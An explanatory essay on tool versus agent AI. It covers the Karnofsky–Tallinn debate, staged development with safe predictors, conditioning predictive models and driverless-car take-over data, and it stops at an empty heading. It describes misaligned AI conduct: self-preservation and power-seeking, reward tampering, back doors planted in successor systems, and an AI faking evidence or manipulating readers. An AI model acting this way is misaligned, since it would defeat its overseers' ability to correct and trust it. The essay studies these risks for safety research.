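# Building AI predictors first to help design safe AI agents

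## What separates a tool or a predictor from an agent?

A tool AI works out a plan and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example of a tool in an email exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Google Maps works out a route and shows it on a screen, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky used the example to describe how people might get the benefits of very capable AI without having it act by itself.

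A predictor outputs probabilities or forecasts, and nobody has trained it to bring about any outcome. Some researchers want developers to build a powerful predictor first and then use it to work out how to build safe agents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the best-developed version of this proposal, called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The proposal depends on a real difference between predictors and agents. They differ in two ways, which are confused in much of the debate since 2011.

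### Karnofsky, Tallinn and the Singularity Institute

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) summarized the case made by the Singularity Institute, a research charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute argued, roughly, that someone would eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The AGI would have a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and would reshape the world to raise that score. People would be unable to stop it, so someone should find a "Friendly" utility function beforehand.

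Karnofsky asked Tallinn in a phone call on 10 May 2011 why the machine had to act at all. If a computer could predict the results of various actions, he argued, its builders could have it report those predictions without acting on them. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might do damage, because a powerful enough machine might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check an answer.

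In an email on 15 May, Karnofsky compared a tool AI to Google Maps. The user states a goal, the software returns instructions and a map, and the user adds a constraint or changes the destination and asks again. "Google Maps doesn't drive your car", he wrote, unless someone makes the effort to connect the two. Neither he nor his correspondent thought such a tool would be harmless. Karnofsky called it enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the tool itself.

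On 24 June Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as three claims, that the first AGI would be like Google Maps, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. He put the chance that all three were true at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky accepted the restatement as close enough for the moment, though he thought it even more likely that narrower AI would overtake the institute's work before any AGI existed. He attributed the disagreement more to philosophy and guesses about how people behave than to computer science. That seems half right, because whether developers would leave such a machine unconnected depends on people, but whether its calculations would have side effects is a question about programs, which the two left open.

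Karnofsky's 2012 critique explained why GiveWell, after repeated requests to evaluate the institute, would not recommend it to donors. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built what it believed to be a Friendly AGI, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because switching it on would mean betting everything on a complicated, untested theory. A tool looked safer to him, and he complained that the institute had hardly discussed the idea. The glossary of LessWrong, the forum where he posted the critique, credits him with the term "tool AI". He also thought a tool might help enough with designing safe agents to make the institute's earlier work on that problem redundant.

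### The program, line by line

In an email of 18 May 2011 Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a short program. With simpler names it looks like this:

```
aim = understand(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = rate(outcome, aim)
    if score beats best_score: keep this action and its score
report(best_action)
```

Suppose someone wants to reach the airport as soon as possible. `understand` turns the request into a scoring rule, "the shorter the trip, the better". Karnofsky assumed that this part would be about as good as a person at grasping what a speaker wants. The loop then goes through the possible actions, which are routes in this case, one at a time. `predict` estimates what would happen if the user took each route, such as a 35-minute trip by the motorway or a 50-minute trip through the town. `rate` turns the estimate into a number,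 and the program keeps the route with the best number so far. After the last route, `report` shows the best one, broken into its parts, with the predictions for different times and conditions so that the user can question them.

Let A be the set of possible actions, D the data, f the prediction function and U the scoring rule. The program finds the action a in A that maximizes U(f(a, D)) and displays it.

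Both A and D are fixed, and the program does not gather more information. In the 2012 version, Karnofsky added that a tool can print a suggestion to collect more data where that would help. Only the `predict` function has to do something beyond the people and computers of the time. When Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named `predict`. Tallinn later wrote that calling the machine an AGI hid every potential problem inside that function. Karnofsky replied that anything that compares several courses of action must be able to estimate an action's consequences without performing it. People do this all the time without affecting the world.

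Now replace `report(best_action)` with `execute(best_action)`. The program has become an agent. It has the same aim as before, makes the same predictions and picks the same winner, but no person stands between the winning plan and the world. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked on question-answering AI, illustrated what that person is for. In the example that Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, gives, somebody asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young. The agent goes out and kills everyone. The tool prints the list, and the user picks the cure. (Armstrong went on to doubt that real lists would be anything like so short or so easy to read.)

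The small size of this change supports both sides of the argument. Karnofsky's point was that anyone who can build an agent this way can build the tool instead by leaving out the instruction to execute. But the tool is also very close to being an agent. Tallinn observed that a trivial "master" program would turn the predictor into one by repeatedly asking it questions and carrying out the answers.

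Karnofsky's argument also assumes that the steps can be separated. He wrote that intelligence seemed to him to involve considering and scoring actions before executing any of them, but that he was not highly confident of this. His caution was justified. Programmers wrote the route planners of 2012 as readable instructions, whereas training sets the billions of numbers that determine what a modern language model computes, and none of them is labeled `predict` or `rate`. Developers can still choose not to connect the model's output to anything, but they cannot tell from the code what goal, if any, the computation behind that output is directed toward.

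### What a system may do, and what its training rewarded

During training, a system repeatedly produces outputs, a formula scores them, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the system to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The resulting system depends heavily on what the score measures.

Sometimes the training score measures accuracy by comparing a forecast with existing data. The effects the forecast might have had if someone had read it don't count toward the score. At other times the score measures results, such as whether a user presses the approval button, a program passes its tests, or a simulated robot stays upright, and training then reinforces outputs for their effects.

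Whether a system may act or only report is separate from what its training rewarded. Whoever installs the system decides whether it may act and can change that quickly, but disconnecting it does not undo its training. Five familiar cases differ in these two respects.

| System | What it may do | What its training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Report a route | Mostly nothing, since programmers wrote the scoring rule; any trained part, such as the estimate of travel time, for accuracy |
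| Language model that learned only to predict text | Report which words are likely to come next | Accuracy about text |
| Chatbot that learned from user approval | Report an answer | A result in the world: the user's approval |
| Coding agent | Act: edit files, run programs | Largely results, such as whether the tests pass |
| Robot car | Act: steer, brake | Accuracy in copying human drivers, or results such as trips without a collision, depending on the developer |

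The chatbot counts as a tool AI because it only reports, and a person decides what to do with the answer. But it isn't a predictor, because its training rewarded an effect on people. Karnofsky argued that there is no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, since its instructions don't include maximising anything in the world. That is a good argument for the program above, taken at face value, but it fails for the chatbot. An answer can win approval because it is true or because it is what the user hoped to hear, and training on approval reinforces both kinds of answer.

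The robot car can go wrong for the opposite reason. A car trained only to predict what a human driver would do next, and whose predictions control the steering, is an agent by the definition above because nobody approves each turn. But its training did not include the results of any driving.

A language model is a predictor, but it predicts text. People write lies, sales talk and fiction, so a model that predicts text well will produce these wherever a person would have written them. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish an AI that explains human behaviour from one that imitates it, and warn that imitation could pass on human flaws and an instinct for self-preservation. They want a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a formal treatment of the same research programme, adds a reason for keeping the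 consequences of predictions out of the training signal. It argues that large-scale harm would take many coordinated errors, and that without a signal that depends on consequences, training would not directly select for the rare predictors that make them.

Published definitions tend to cover either what a system does or how it was made, but not both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as one that can plan towards goals, adapt over many steps and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. It does not mention how the system was trained. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by a participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 16* (2014), defined a tool as a system that its makers did not design to show goal-directed behaviour. This definition leaves open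 what the system may do. Two people using these definitions could agree on every fact about the approval-trained chatbot and still disagree about whether it is an agent or a tool. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, came closest to separating the two questions in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), which sorts AI systems by how far they act on their own preferences and by how much say people keep in what they do.

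Bostrom's own classification, which Tallinn had already put to Karnofsky in May 2011 while the book was in preparation, sorts systems by what they may do:

- An oracle does nothing but answer questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts by itself in the world, in pursuit of aims that may be long-range.

An oracle could be a tool with no goals or, as Grace notes in her summary of the book, a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Karnofsky knew the word mainly in the second sense, as an agent "trapped in a box", so he insisted that his tool was something else. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, describe an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Those answers can still affect the world, because people act on them.

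### Why goals are the worry

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The difficulty is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs or actions earned reward. Developers choose the reward as a stand-in for what they want, but it is never a perfect match. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to drafting a law, where someone with enough to gain will find a way to obey the letter while defeating the purpose. They add that even a perfect reward would not be enough, because a system can learn a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but departs from the intended goal in use.

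A wrong goal does little harm in a weak system. The larger worry is that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. Suppose a system's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. Even without fear of death or greed, it has both reasons, because it can prove nothing more once it is switched off and can prove more with more computers. The same would be true if the goal were profit or clean rivers. Bengio and colleagues conclude that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever the initial goal. They also cite a theoretical result that if a system can seize control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, it maximises reward by doing so and then protecting itself.

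The argument shows what a capable and consistent pursuer of goals would find useful, but not that training produces such systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews attempts to show that it does. These include the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward, will encourage systems to game the reward knowingly, form unintended goals and seek power in pursuit of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI in a way that would be impossible or extremely difficult to reverse. Such a loss would require systems that can evade oversight and carry out long plans, and that have a propensity to use those abilities to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues themselves call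 the likelihood unknown and base their case on precaution.

All of this assumes a system with goals. In part of his critique, reposted by a forum member as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), Karnofsky pointed out that the usual reference for the argument, a paper by Steve Omohundro, defines artificial intelligence as something that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. A system without goals would have no reason to resist being switched off. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, was not persuaded that this made a planning machine safe and argued that such a machine would have hidden hazards of its own.

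Staged development is the plan to build a trustworthy predictor first, one with no goals that its answers could serve. Developers would then use it to design, check or run later agents.

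## How could a predictor help people design a safe agent?

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's two reasons for expecting a tool to make the institute's earlier work on Friendliness redundant. People could examine the tool's reasoning without fearing that it was deliberately misleading them, and they could test a utility function in the tool before putting it into an agent. He did not describe such a test, but his own program could run one by using the candidate function as its scoring rule. If the highest-scoring plan was to kill everyone, the designers would see that in the program's printed output.

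He had made a broader argument to Tallinn in 2011. He expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence, a team of people and computers would outperform people alone before a computer did so by itself. Later in the exchange he imagined a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, but did it better than any person, and would soon surpass the institute's work.

Tallinn also expected developers to use early AI to build later AI. In an email of 17 May, published as part of his exchange with Karnofsky, he compared this to the way compilers compile themselves. A compiler translates code into instructions that a machine can run. Programmers often write a new version of a compiler in the language it translates, then use the old version to translate it. Tallinn gave this as a reason to expect AI that repeatedly improves itself. Karnofsky replied that the comparison described people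 building tools and working with them, which is far from a program that rewrites itself unsupervised until it is smarter than they are. The comparison also suggests a risk in the staged plan, because a fault that somebody hides in the old compiler can pass into the new one.

Staged development would use the tool to create another kind of AGI, which Tallinn's summary of Karnofsky's position claimed nobody would do. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) called it "crazy dangerous" to have the most advanced agents do AI research, as companies plan to, because an agent with its own goals might put back doors into its successor. Bengio and colleagues would instead use the predictor to help answer whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. The answer to the first question might be no, but they want to ask it anyway,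 partly because people may one day need a safe agent to defend them against a rogue one.

### What has to be true for the plan to work

The argument for staging has four premises:

1. People can make a powerful predictor safe before they can make a powerful agent safe.
2. A safe predictor can be strong enough to advance alignment research.
3. People can check the predictor's answers, or have good reason to trust the ones they cannot check.
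4. People have time to use the answers before somebody builds a dangerous agent without them.

The plan depends on all four premises. Tallinn objected to Karnofsky's scenario partly because it required too many claims to be true together, and the same objection applies here. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 24%. Rival plans also depend on long chains of assumptions, so this does not make the plan a bad one.

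The main argument for making a predictor safe first is that prediction is a simple goal, so training is more likely to produce a real predictor than an agent with the right goals. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which examines what people could safely do with a very capable text predictor. They acknowledge that training a model to predict text might instead produce a loose bundle of rules of thumb, an agent that tries to maximize its accuracy over the long run, or an agent that only pretends to predict while it seeks power. They hope that tools for inspecting the inside of a model can deal with the remaining doubt, and they concede that people can do nothing safely with a model if they know only that it learned from a prediction task.

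Hubinger and colleagues think careful use of a predictor could produce anything up to the limit of what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. They hope that the first AI systems able to transform society will stay below that level, and that the research these systems produce will be good enough to align the next ones. Research much better than people could write would help most, but it is also the hardest to get safely.

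The plan's weakest premise may be that there will be enough time to carry it out. Anyone who can use a predictor for safety research can also use it to make AI more capable. They might not even need new research, because they could train a model to choose actions that lead to predicted futures a predicted person approves of. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a strong predictor to shorten the time before dangerous agents arrive, and they think very little time will remain once a predictor can produce a full solution to AI safety. They propose starting early with weak predictors. For example, they suggest a model that imitates a single researcher who is well rested and in a good mood every day. Researchers work much better on their best days than on their worst, so even a model that only reproduced the good days could help plan experiments, criticize arguments and write code.

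### Four uses, and what it costs to check the answers

Checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it. The 617-digit number RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes with ordinary computers and known methods would take impossibly long, but anyone who had them could confirm them with one multiplication. If answers in alignment research were this easy to check, people could safely take them from a predictor they did not trust at all. How easy they are to check depends on what people ask for.

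People might ask the predictor for ideas and proofs, with a request such as "Propose five ways to train an agent so that it never resists being switched off, and prove what you can about each." If the predictor writes a proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, no matter where the proof came from. But the program does not check whether the proof's assumptions fit the real agent. A proof that an agent will always obey its off switch may assume, for example, that nobody can tamper with the switch. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that formal checking will help much, because people know how to verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI. An idea without a proof takes more work to check, since somebody has to build and test it, although that may still be less work than thinking of the idea in the first place.

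The predictor can also propose the tests. Bengio and colleagues would have it hold several theories at once and look for the experiment that is likely to narrow them down most. The usual measure is information gain:

gain = H(T) − E[H(T | O)]

H(T) is the uncertainty about which theory T is true, measured in bits, and E[H(T | O)] is the uncertainty people expect to have left after seeing the outcome O. Suppose a small agent keeps blocking the command that switches it off. One theory is that it avoids every kind of shutdown, and the other is that it blocks the command only while it has a task to finish. If each theory has a 50% chance of being true, H(T) is 1 bit. Engineers could send the command after the agent has finished its task. If the agent has a 90% chance of blocking it under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. They would learn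 nothing about which theory is true by sending the command in the middle of a task, because the chance of blocking is 90% under both.

People carry out the experiment and feed the result into the next round. This gives them a check that does not depend on the predictor, because they can see whether the agent blocks the command. A bad ranking could still lead them to skip the experiments that matter. Some experiments are also dangerous, so Bengio and colleagues would screen each proposal for harm before anybody ran it.

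Designers can also ask the predictor how a design would behave: "If we train this agent as planned and let it run a shipping company for a year, how likely is it to copy itself to a computer outside our control?" The only direct way to check the answer is to build the agent and let it run, which costs more than the forecast and takes the risk the designers were asking about. They can also compare many of the predictor's smaller forecasts with what happened. About one in ten of the events it rated at 10% should have occurred. But a good record with weak agents in short trials is limited evidence about a strong agent over a year.

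A predictor could forecast how the world will look after an agent's release, but the forecast could mislead people if the agent can fake what they see. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a predictor that forecasts what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the image is the same as if the diamond were still there. An agent that had taken over might likewise make everything look fine, so they would give no credence to a forecast that the world will look wonderful after the agent's release. They would probably believe a forecast of ruin, because such an agent has much less reason to fake that. A forecast of ruin might be enough to persuade the makers of a slightly superhuman agent not to release it, but this check would miss any agent that was good enough at faking.

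People can also use the predictor to look for flaws in a design. For example, they could give it an agent's code and training plan and ask for an input that makes the agent switch off its own activity log. If the predictor returns one, engineers can try it on a sealed test machine within minutes, even if finding it would have taken them months. If its answer is that no such input exists, they would have to repeat the whole search to be sure. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor to generate stress tests, mark dangerous cases and suggest changes throughout an agent's training.

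Back doors are harder to find than to plant. A programmer can plant one in an afternoon that reviewers fail to notice for years. Bengio and colleagues argue for having a trusted predictor help with the design, rather than an untrusted agent, mainly because the agent's code might contain back doors that no reviewer could detect.

Finally, the predictor can become part of the finished agent. Before every action, such as deleting 4,000 files, the surrounding software has the predictor estimate how likely the action is to harm anyone. A guardrail blocks the action if the probability is above a limit. In his talk, Bengio compared the predictor in this role to a prison guard, who has to be honest even if the prisoner isn't. A person could check an estimate only by working out the likely consequences again, and doing this for every action would mean approving each one, which would turn the agent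 back into a tool. People can compare the estimates for a sample of allowed actions with what happened afterwards, but blocked actions have no outcomes to compare, so it is harder to notice when the guardrail blocks the wrong things.

Checking a predictor's answer works best when the answer contains its own evidence, as a formal proof or a successful attack does. A claim that a design is safe is harder to check because it covers everything the agent might do, so people who rely on it need grounds to trust whatever produced it.

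### Asking for research that nobody has written yet

People can change a predictor's estimate of what comes next by changing the text it has to continue, which researchers call conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues propose using conditioning to get alignment research sooner. People would give the predictor the beginning of a good paper that does not exist yet, and it would write the rest.

The text so far can be a clue to what is going on in the world. Let w stand for one possible state of the world. A good predictor's estimate then behaves roughly like this:

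P(text | clues) = Σ P(w | clues) × P(text | w, clues)

The predictor works back from the clues to all the states that could have produced them, then sums over those states to predict the text that would follow. Hubinger and colleagues give an example: if you learn that somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday, although nothing was visible. Similarly, if a text shows a researcher starting a project and then gives the heading of a report from a year later, the predictor has to fill in a year of work that nobody has done.

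To get a paper from 2035, someone would prompt the predictor with a title, the date and the address of a website that serious researchers use. The title alone would not be enough, because "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could be a serious book or an April Fools' joke. Adding news reports about the paper and signed statements from experts who had checked it would make a joke less likely. Because all these clues are text, people can condition on experts praising the paper but not on the paper being correct.

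Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When they entered the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model generated text saying that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, a reference to the research group Alignment Research Center, the generated text claimed to present a full solution and outlined the report that would contain it. They used the first output in each case. The two samples show that a few words can change what a model writes, but not that it had a solution. The model had also gone through further training after learning to predict text, which makes the result harder to interpret.

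Giving the model a future date worked less well. Hubinger and colleagues removed an example that used one because further tests left them unsure that the effect was real. GPT-3.5 kept writing from the standpoint of its own time even when they instructed it otherwise. A related model often classified newspaper excerpts as fake when they were dated after 2022, including some it had classified as real with earlier dates. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. This is a problem because a model that treats text from the future as fiction will write fiction. They suggest that it might help to train the model on data in chronological order, so that it always has to predict what comes later, or to attach the true date and web address to every training text.

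### Why the predictor may imitate an AI

Hubinger and colleagues point out that the players in an exceptionally strong game of chess would almost certainly have been people in 1990, but machines by 2022. The same could happen with research. If AI systems write most of the best papers in 2035, a predictor asked for an excellent paper from that year will probably produce what an AI system would have written.

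GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended it by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. When Hubinger and colleagues put the question of authorship at the top, before the model had written the article, it gave the name Sophia. This suggests that the model had treated its own prose as a sign of an AI author, though the researchers note other possible explanations, including its further training.

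A paper by an AI can be good, but some AI authors might be misaligned and might write to manipulate their readers. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how asking for a high-quality paper affects that risk. In 2035, people write 20% of papers, aligned AI systems write 72% and misaligned ones write 8%. Of the papers by people, 1% are excellent, compared with 20% of the papers by either kind of AI.

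| Author | Share of all papers | Chance that a paper is excellent | Excellent papers, as a share of all papers | Share of excellent papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Aligned AI | 72% | 20% | 14.4% | 88.9% |
| Misaligned AI | 8% | 20% | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 16.2% | 100% |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it, and the last column is each product divided by their total, 16.2%. Asking for an excellent paper from 2035, rather than any paper from that year, raises the chance of an AI author from 80% to about 99% and the chance of a misaligned author from 8% to about 10%.

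The rise from 8% to 10% is small because AI systems already wrote most of the papers, so most of the risk came from choosing 2035. The example also assumes that aligned and misaligned systems are equally good at writing excellent papers, which may be too optimistic. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI might publish alignment work so that a predictor will show it to people in the past. If misaligned systems wrote excellent papers twice as often, they would have written 18% of the excellent papers.

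A predictor that imitates a malign superintelligence can be dangerous even if it has no bad intentions and isn't superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who sincerely tries to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should follow that researcher's advice. The training data doesn't have to contain any such AI, because the predictor only needs to assign some probability to one existing. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that merely reading such an output is always fatal. That seems too strong for a weak predictor, whose imitation would be poor, but they chose this assumption because they wanted ways to avoid producing such outputs at all.

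Sampling more papers can raise the risk of getting one from a misaligned author. If each paper has a 10% chance of coming from such an author and the draws are independent, ten papers would include at least one about 65% of the time. But the draws may not be independent. The predictor may have good evidence about whether the AI systems of 2035 are aligned, so that the 10% reflects only people's uncertainty. In that case, either all the papers come from misaligned authors or none do, and asking for more adds no risk.

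Using a predictor to get research papers from the future has a deeper problem. The papers are dangerous if AI turns out badly by 2035, and they are safe to read only if it turns out well, in which case people were going to be safe anyway. Hubinger and colleagues accept that unless someone finds a way around this, the method does not lower the overall risk from AI. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to estimate what is true, and those estimates would not depend in the same way on who is likely to be writing in 2035.

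### What careful questions can fix

The most direct remedy is to describe a world in which people still do the research. The clues might report an earthquake that destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or a long slump in AI funding. Hubinger and colleagues even suggest a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive, since people could read the survivors' work without the war having to happen. Suppose that in such a world AI systems write only 1% of papers, and that one in ten of those systems is misaligned, as before. AI systems would still write about 17% of the excellent papers, but misaligned ones would write only 1.7% of them, down from 10%.

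This protection disappears when people ask for too much. For example, they might request a paper that completely solves alignment. If one human paper in a million and one AI paper in a hundred did so, the probability that an AI wrote the requested paper would be about 99%, even in the world with almost no AI authors.

A second limit comes from the clues themselves. The predictor may give some probability, q, to the possibility that a malign superintelligence already exists and can fake any clue. Let e be the probability that the clues would appear if no such AI existed. Once the clues are in place, the probability that the AI is behind them is

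q / (q + (1 − q) × e)

If q is one in a thousand, the result is about 9% when the clues have a probability of one in a hundred, and 99% when they have a probability of one in a hundred thousand. An elaborate story meant to exclude AI can therefore make an AI the most likely explanation for it. The formula assumes that the AI knows exactly which clues people will choose. Hubinger and colleagues say that this is not fully true, so the real figures should be lower by an unknown amount.

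Developers could reduce q by training the predictor only on text from before powerful AI was plausible and asking it only about the years up to the present, but they would lose much of their data. If they trained on recent text and then asked about an invented past, the predictor would have evidence that the war or earthquake never happened, and might continue the story as fiction or as the work of a manipulator. They could also keep recent text but remove everything AI systems wrote, in the hope that the predictor never learns to imitate an AI. Some AI text would probably slip through, a malign superintelligence could get people to write what it wanted, and nobody knows how to control exactly what a model learns from such a gap.

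Another approach is to accept that an AI may have written the predicted text, and to choose clues that make an aligned AI the more likely author. The clues might state that every major company had adopted some safer way of building agents. This helps only if people already have a good idea of what that way is, and Hubinger and colleagues don't think anyone does. If the predictor's evidence showed that the method does not work, a report of its success would instead lead the predictor to assign a higher probability to the report being a mistake or a trick.

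People could also divide the research into pieces and ask for many short projects at once, each modest enough to be believable. They could not feed the results of one project into the next, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight would be much less believable than the same research done over a year. That rules out most work in which each step depends on the one before.

Asking for less seems to be the most dependable remedy. Suppose people ask for a good paper rather than an excellent one, and that 20% of human papers and 60% of AI papers are good. If AI systems write 1% of papers, the share of good papers that come from misaligned AI drops to about 0.3%. Hubinger and colleagues would make a series of increasingly demanding requests and stop as soon as the answers no longer improved, since going further would add risk without producing better research.

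A careful developer may not have enough time for this kind of caution. Following an earlier model, Hubinger and colleagues weigh the danger that a predictor imitates a malign AI against the danger that another developer causes a disaster while the careful one is still asking small questions. More ambitious requests reduce the second danger but increase the first. They think conditioning can do much better than waiting and hoping if the predictor assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing. One reason is that the imagined researchers have an easier job than real ones, because they only need to find the answer, not carry it out. None of the remedies works for a predictor of unlimited ability, because it would have only AI authors to imitate when asked for work beyond what any conceivable group of people could write.

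## Which tasks, such as driving, need a system that acts by itself?

Commenters on Karnofsky's 2012 critique raised driving as an objection to tool AI. A passenger wants to be driven somewhere, and a machine that only answers questions can't do that, however good its answers are. A driver would also have to act on a suggestion to brake immediately, whereas people can spend a week reading a research paper before they act on it.

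### Approving every turn of the wheel

A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres a second. If it showed each manoeuvre on a screen and waited five seconds for someone to press a button, it would travel 139 metres before acting. With good brakes on a dry road, it could have stopped in about 50 metres.

The five seconds are a guess, but researchers have measured a similar delay, the time people take to resume control of a car that has been driving itself. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Timing started when the car gave a warning or a hazard appeared, and stopped when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres. It fell to 2.25 seconds (63 metres) in urgent situations and rose to 3.61 seconds (100 metres) for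 drivers with a phone or other device in their hands. The averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

Almost all of these studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that the analysis did not cover how well people drove once they had control. Warnings help, but estimates differ on how much. Zhang and colleagues found that a warning saved 0.58 seconds on average, while *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a reduction of about 65%. At about 100 km/h, even a driver who reacted in one second would travel 28 metres before responding.

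Approving a proposal might be quicker than taking over, because a person whose only job was to approve would already be watching the road. It might also be slower, because that person would have to understand the proposal as well as the traffic. But a take-over happens only occasionally, whereas steering needs small corrections several times a second. Anyone who watched closely enough to judge every correction would be doing most of the work of driving, and waiting for their approval would add a delay.

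Driving requires someone or something to act, but that could be a person using software as a tool, as drivers have done with route planners for years. Keeping this arrangement means accepting the time people spend driving and the rate at which they crash.

### Crashes per million miles

The newest peer-reviewed figures come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), part of the safety research of Waymo, a driverless taxi company. It compares 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to the end of January 2025, with human driving in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer (confidence interval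 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

On its website, Waymo reports 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026 and 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. These figures have not been peer reviewed. Waymo raises the benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

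In *Rise of the machines*, which has not yet passed peer review, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Companies had to report even light scrapes by their automated cars, while people often don't report a dented bumper. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The reduction was larger for injury crashes than for crashes overall, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty.

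In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues left out freeways, where the cars did not yet drive without a person, and they warn that beating the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted, does not make a fleet safe. Waymo's record is also too short to show much about deaths. Its cars drove 50 million miles without being involved in a fatal crash, while human drivers in the study were involved in one about every 45 million miles. A fleet with the same rate as the human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of matching Waymo's record.

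The figures also don't apply to other companies. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for anyone to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. Its results are consistent with the mileage studies, but a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still have far too many of them. Uber and Cruise closed their self-driving programmes after notorious crashes involving pedestrians. An Uber test vehicle killed one in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged one whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

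All these studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, and none compares them with cars whose passenger approves each manoeuvre. Given the take-over times, testing such a car on a public road would be dangerous.

### When the car asks and a person answers

Driverless fleets still depend on people. Waymo uses remote assistance, in which a person advises the car, rather than remote operation, in which a person works its controls from a distance. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, for example, the car stops and sends a person in an office pictures and a request to cross the centre line. The person says yes or marks a path on the screen. The car then does the steering, and it brakes without further advice if a cyclist comes the other way. Because the person only advises, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues could describe the cars in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*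 as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely".

This reverses Karnofsky's Google Maps example, since the machine drives and the person answers questions. The arrangement works for questions like the one about the tree because the car can stay stopped for a minute or two while it waits for an answer. There is no time to send a question when a car is about to hit a child.

In remote assistance, the person sees only the situations that the car's software flags as doubtful. If the software mistakes a child for a shadow and doesn't flag the situation, the person is never consulted. Remote assistance is therefore a poor way to catch the software's mistakes, though it works well for freeing a car that is stuck. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much people contribute, because the federal crash reports do not separate remote assistance from remote operation.

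### Four tests

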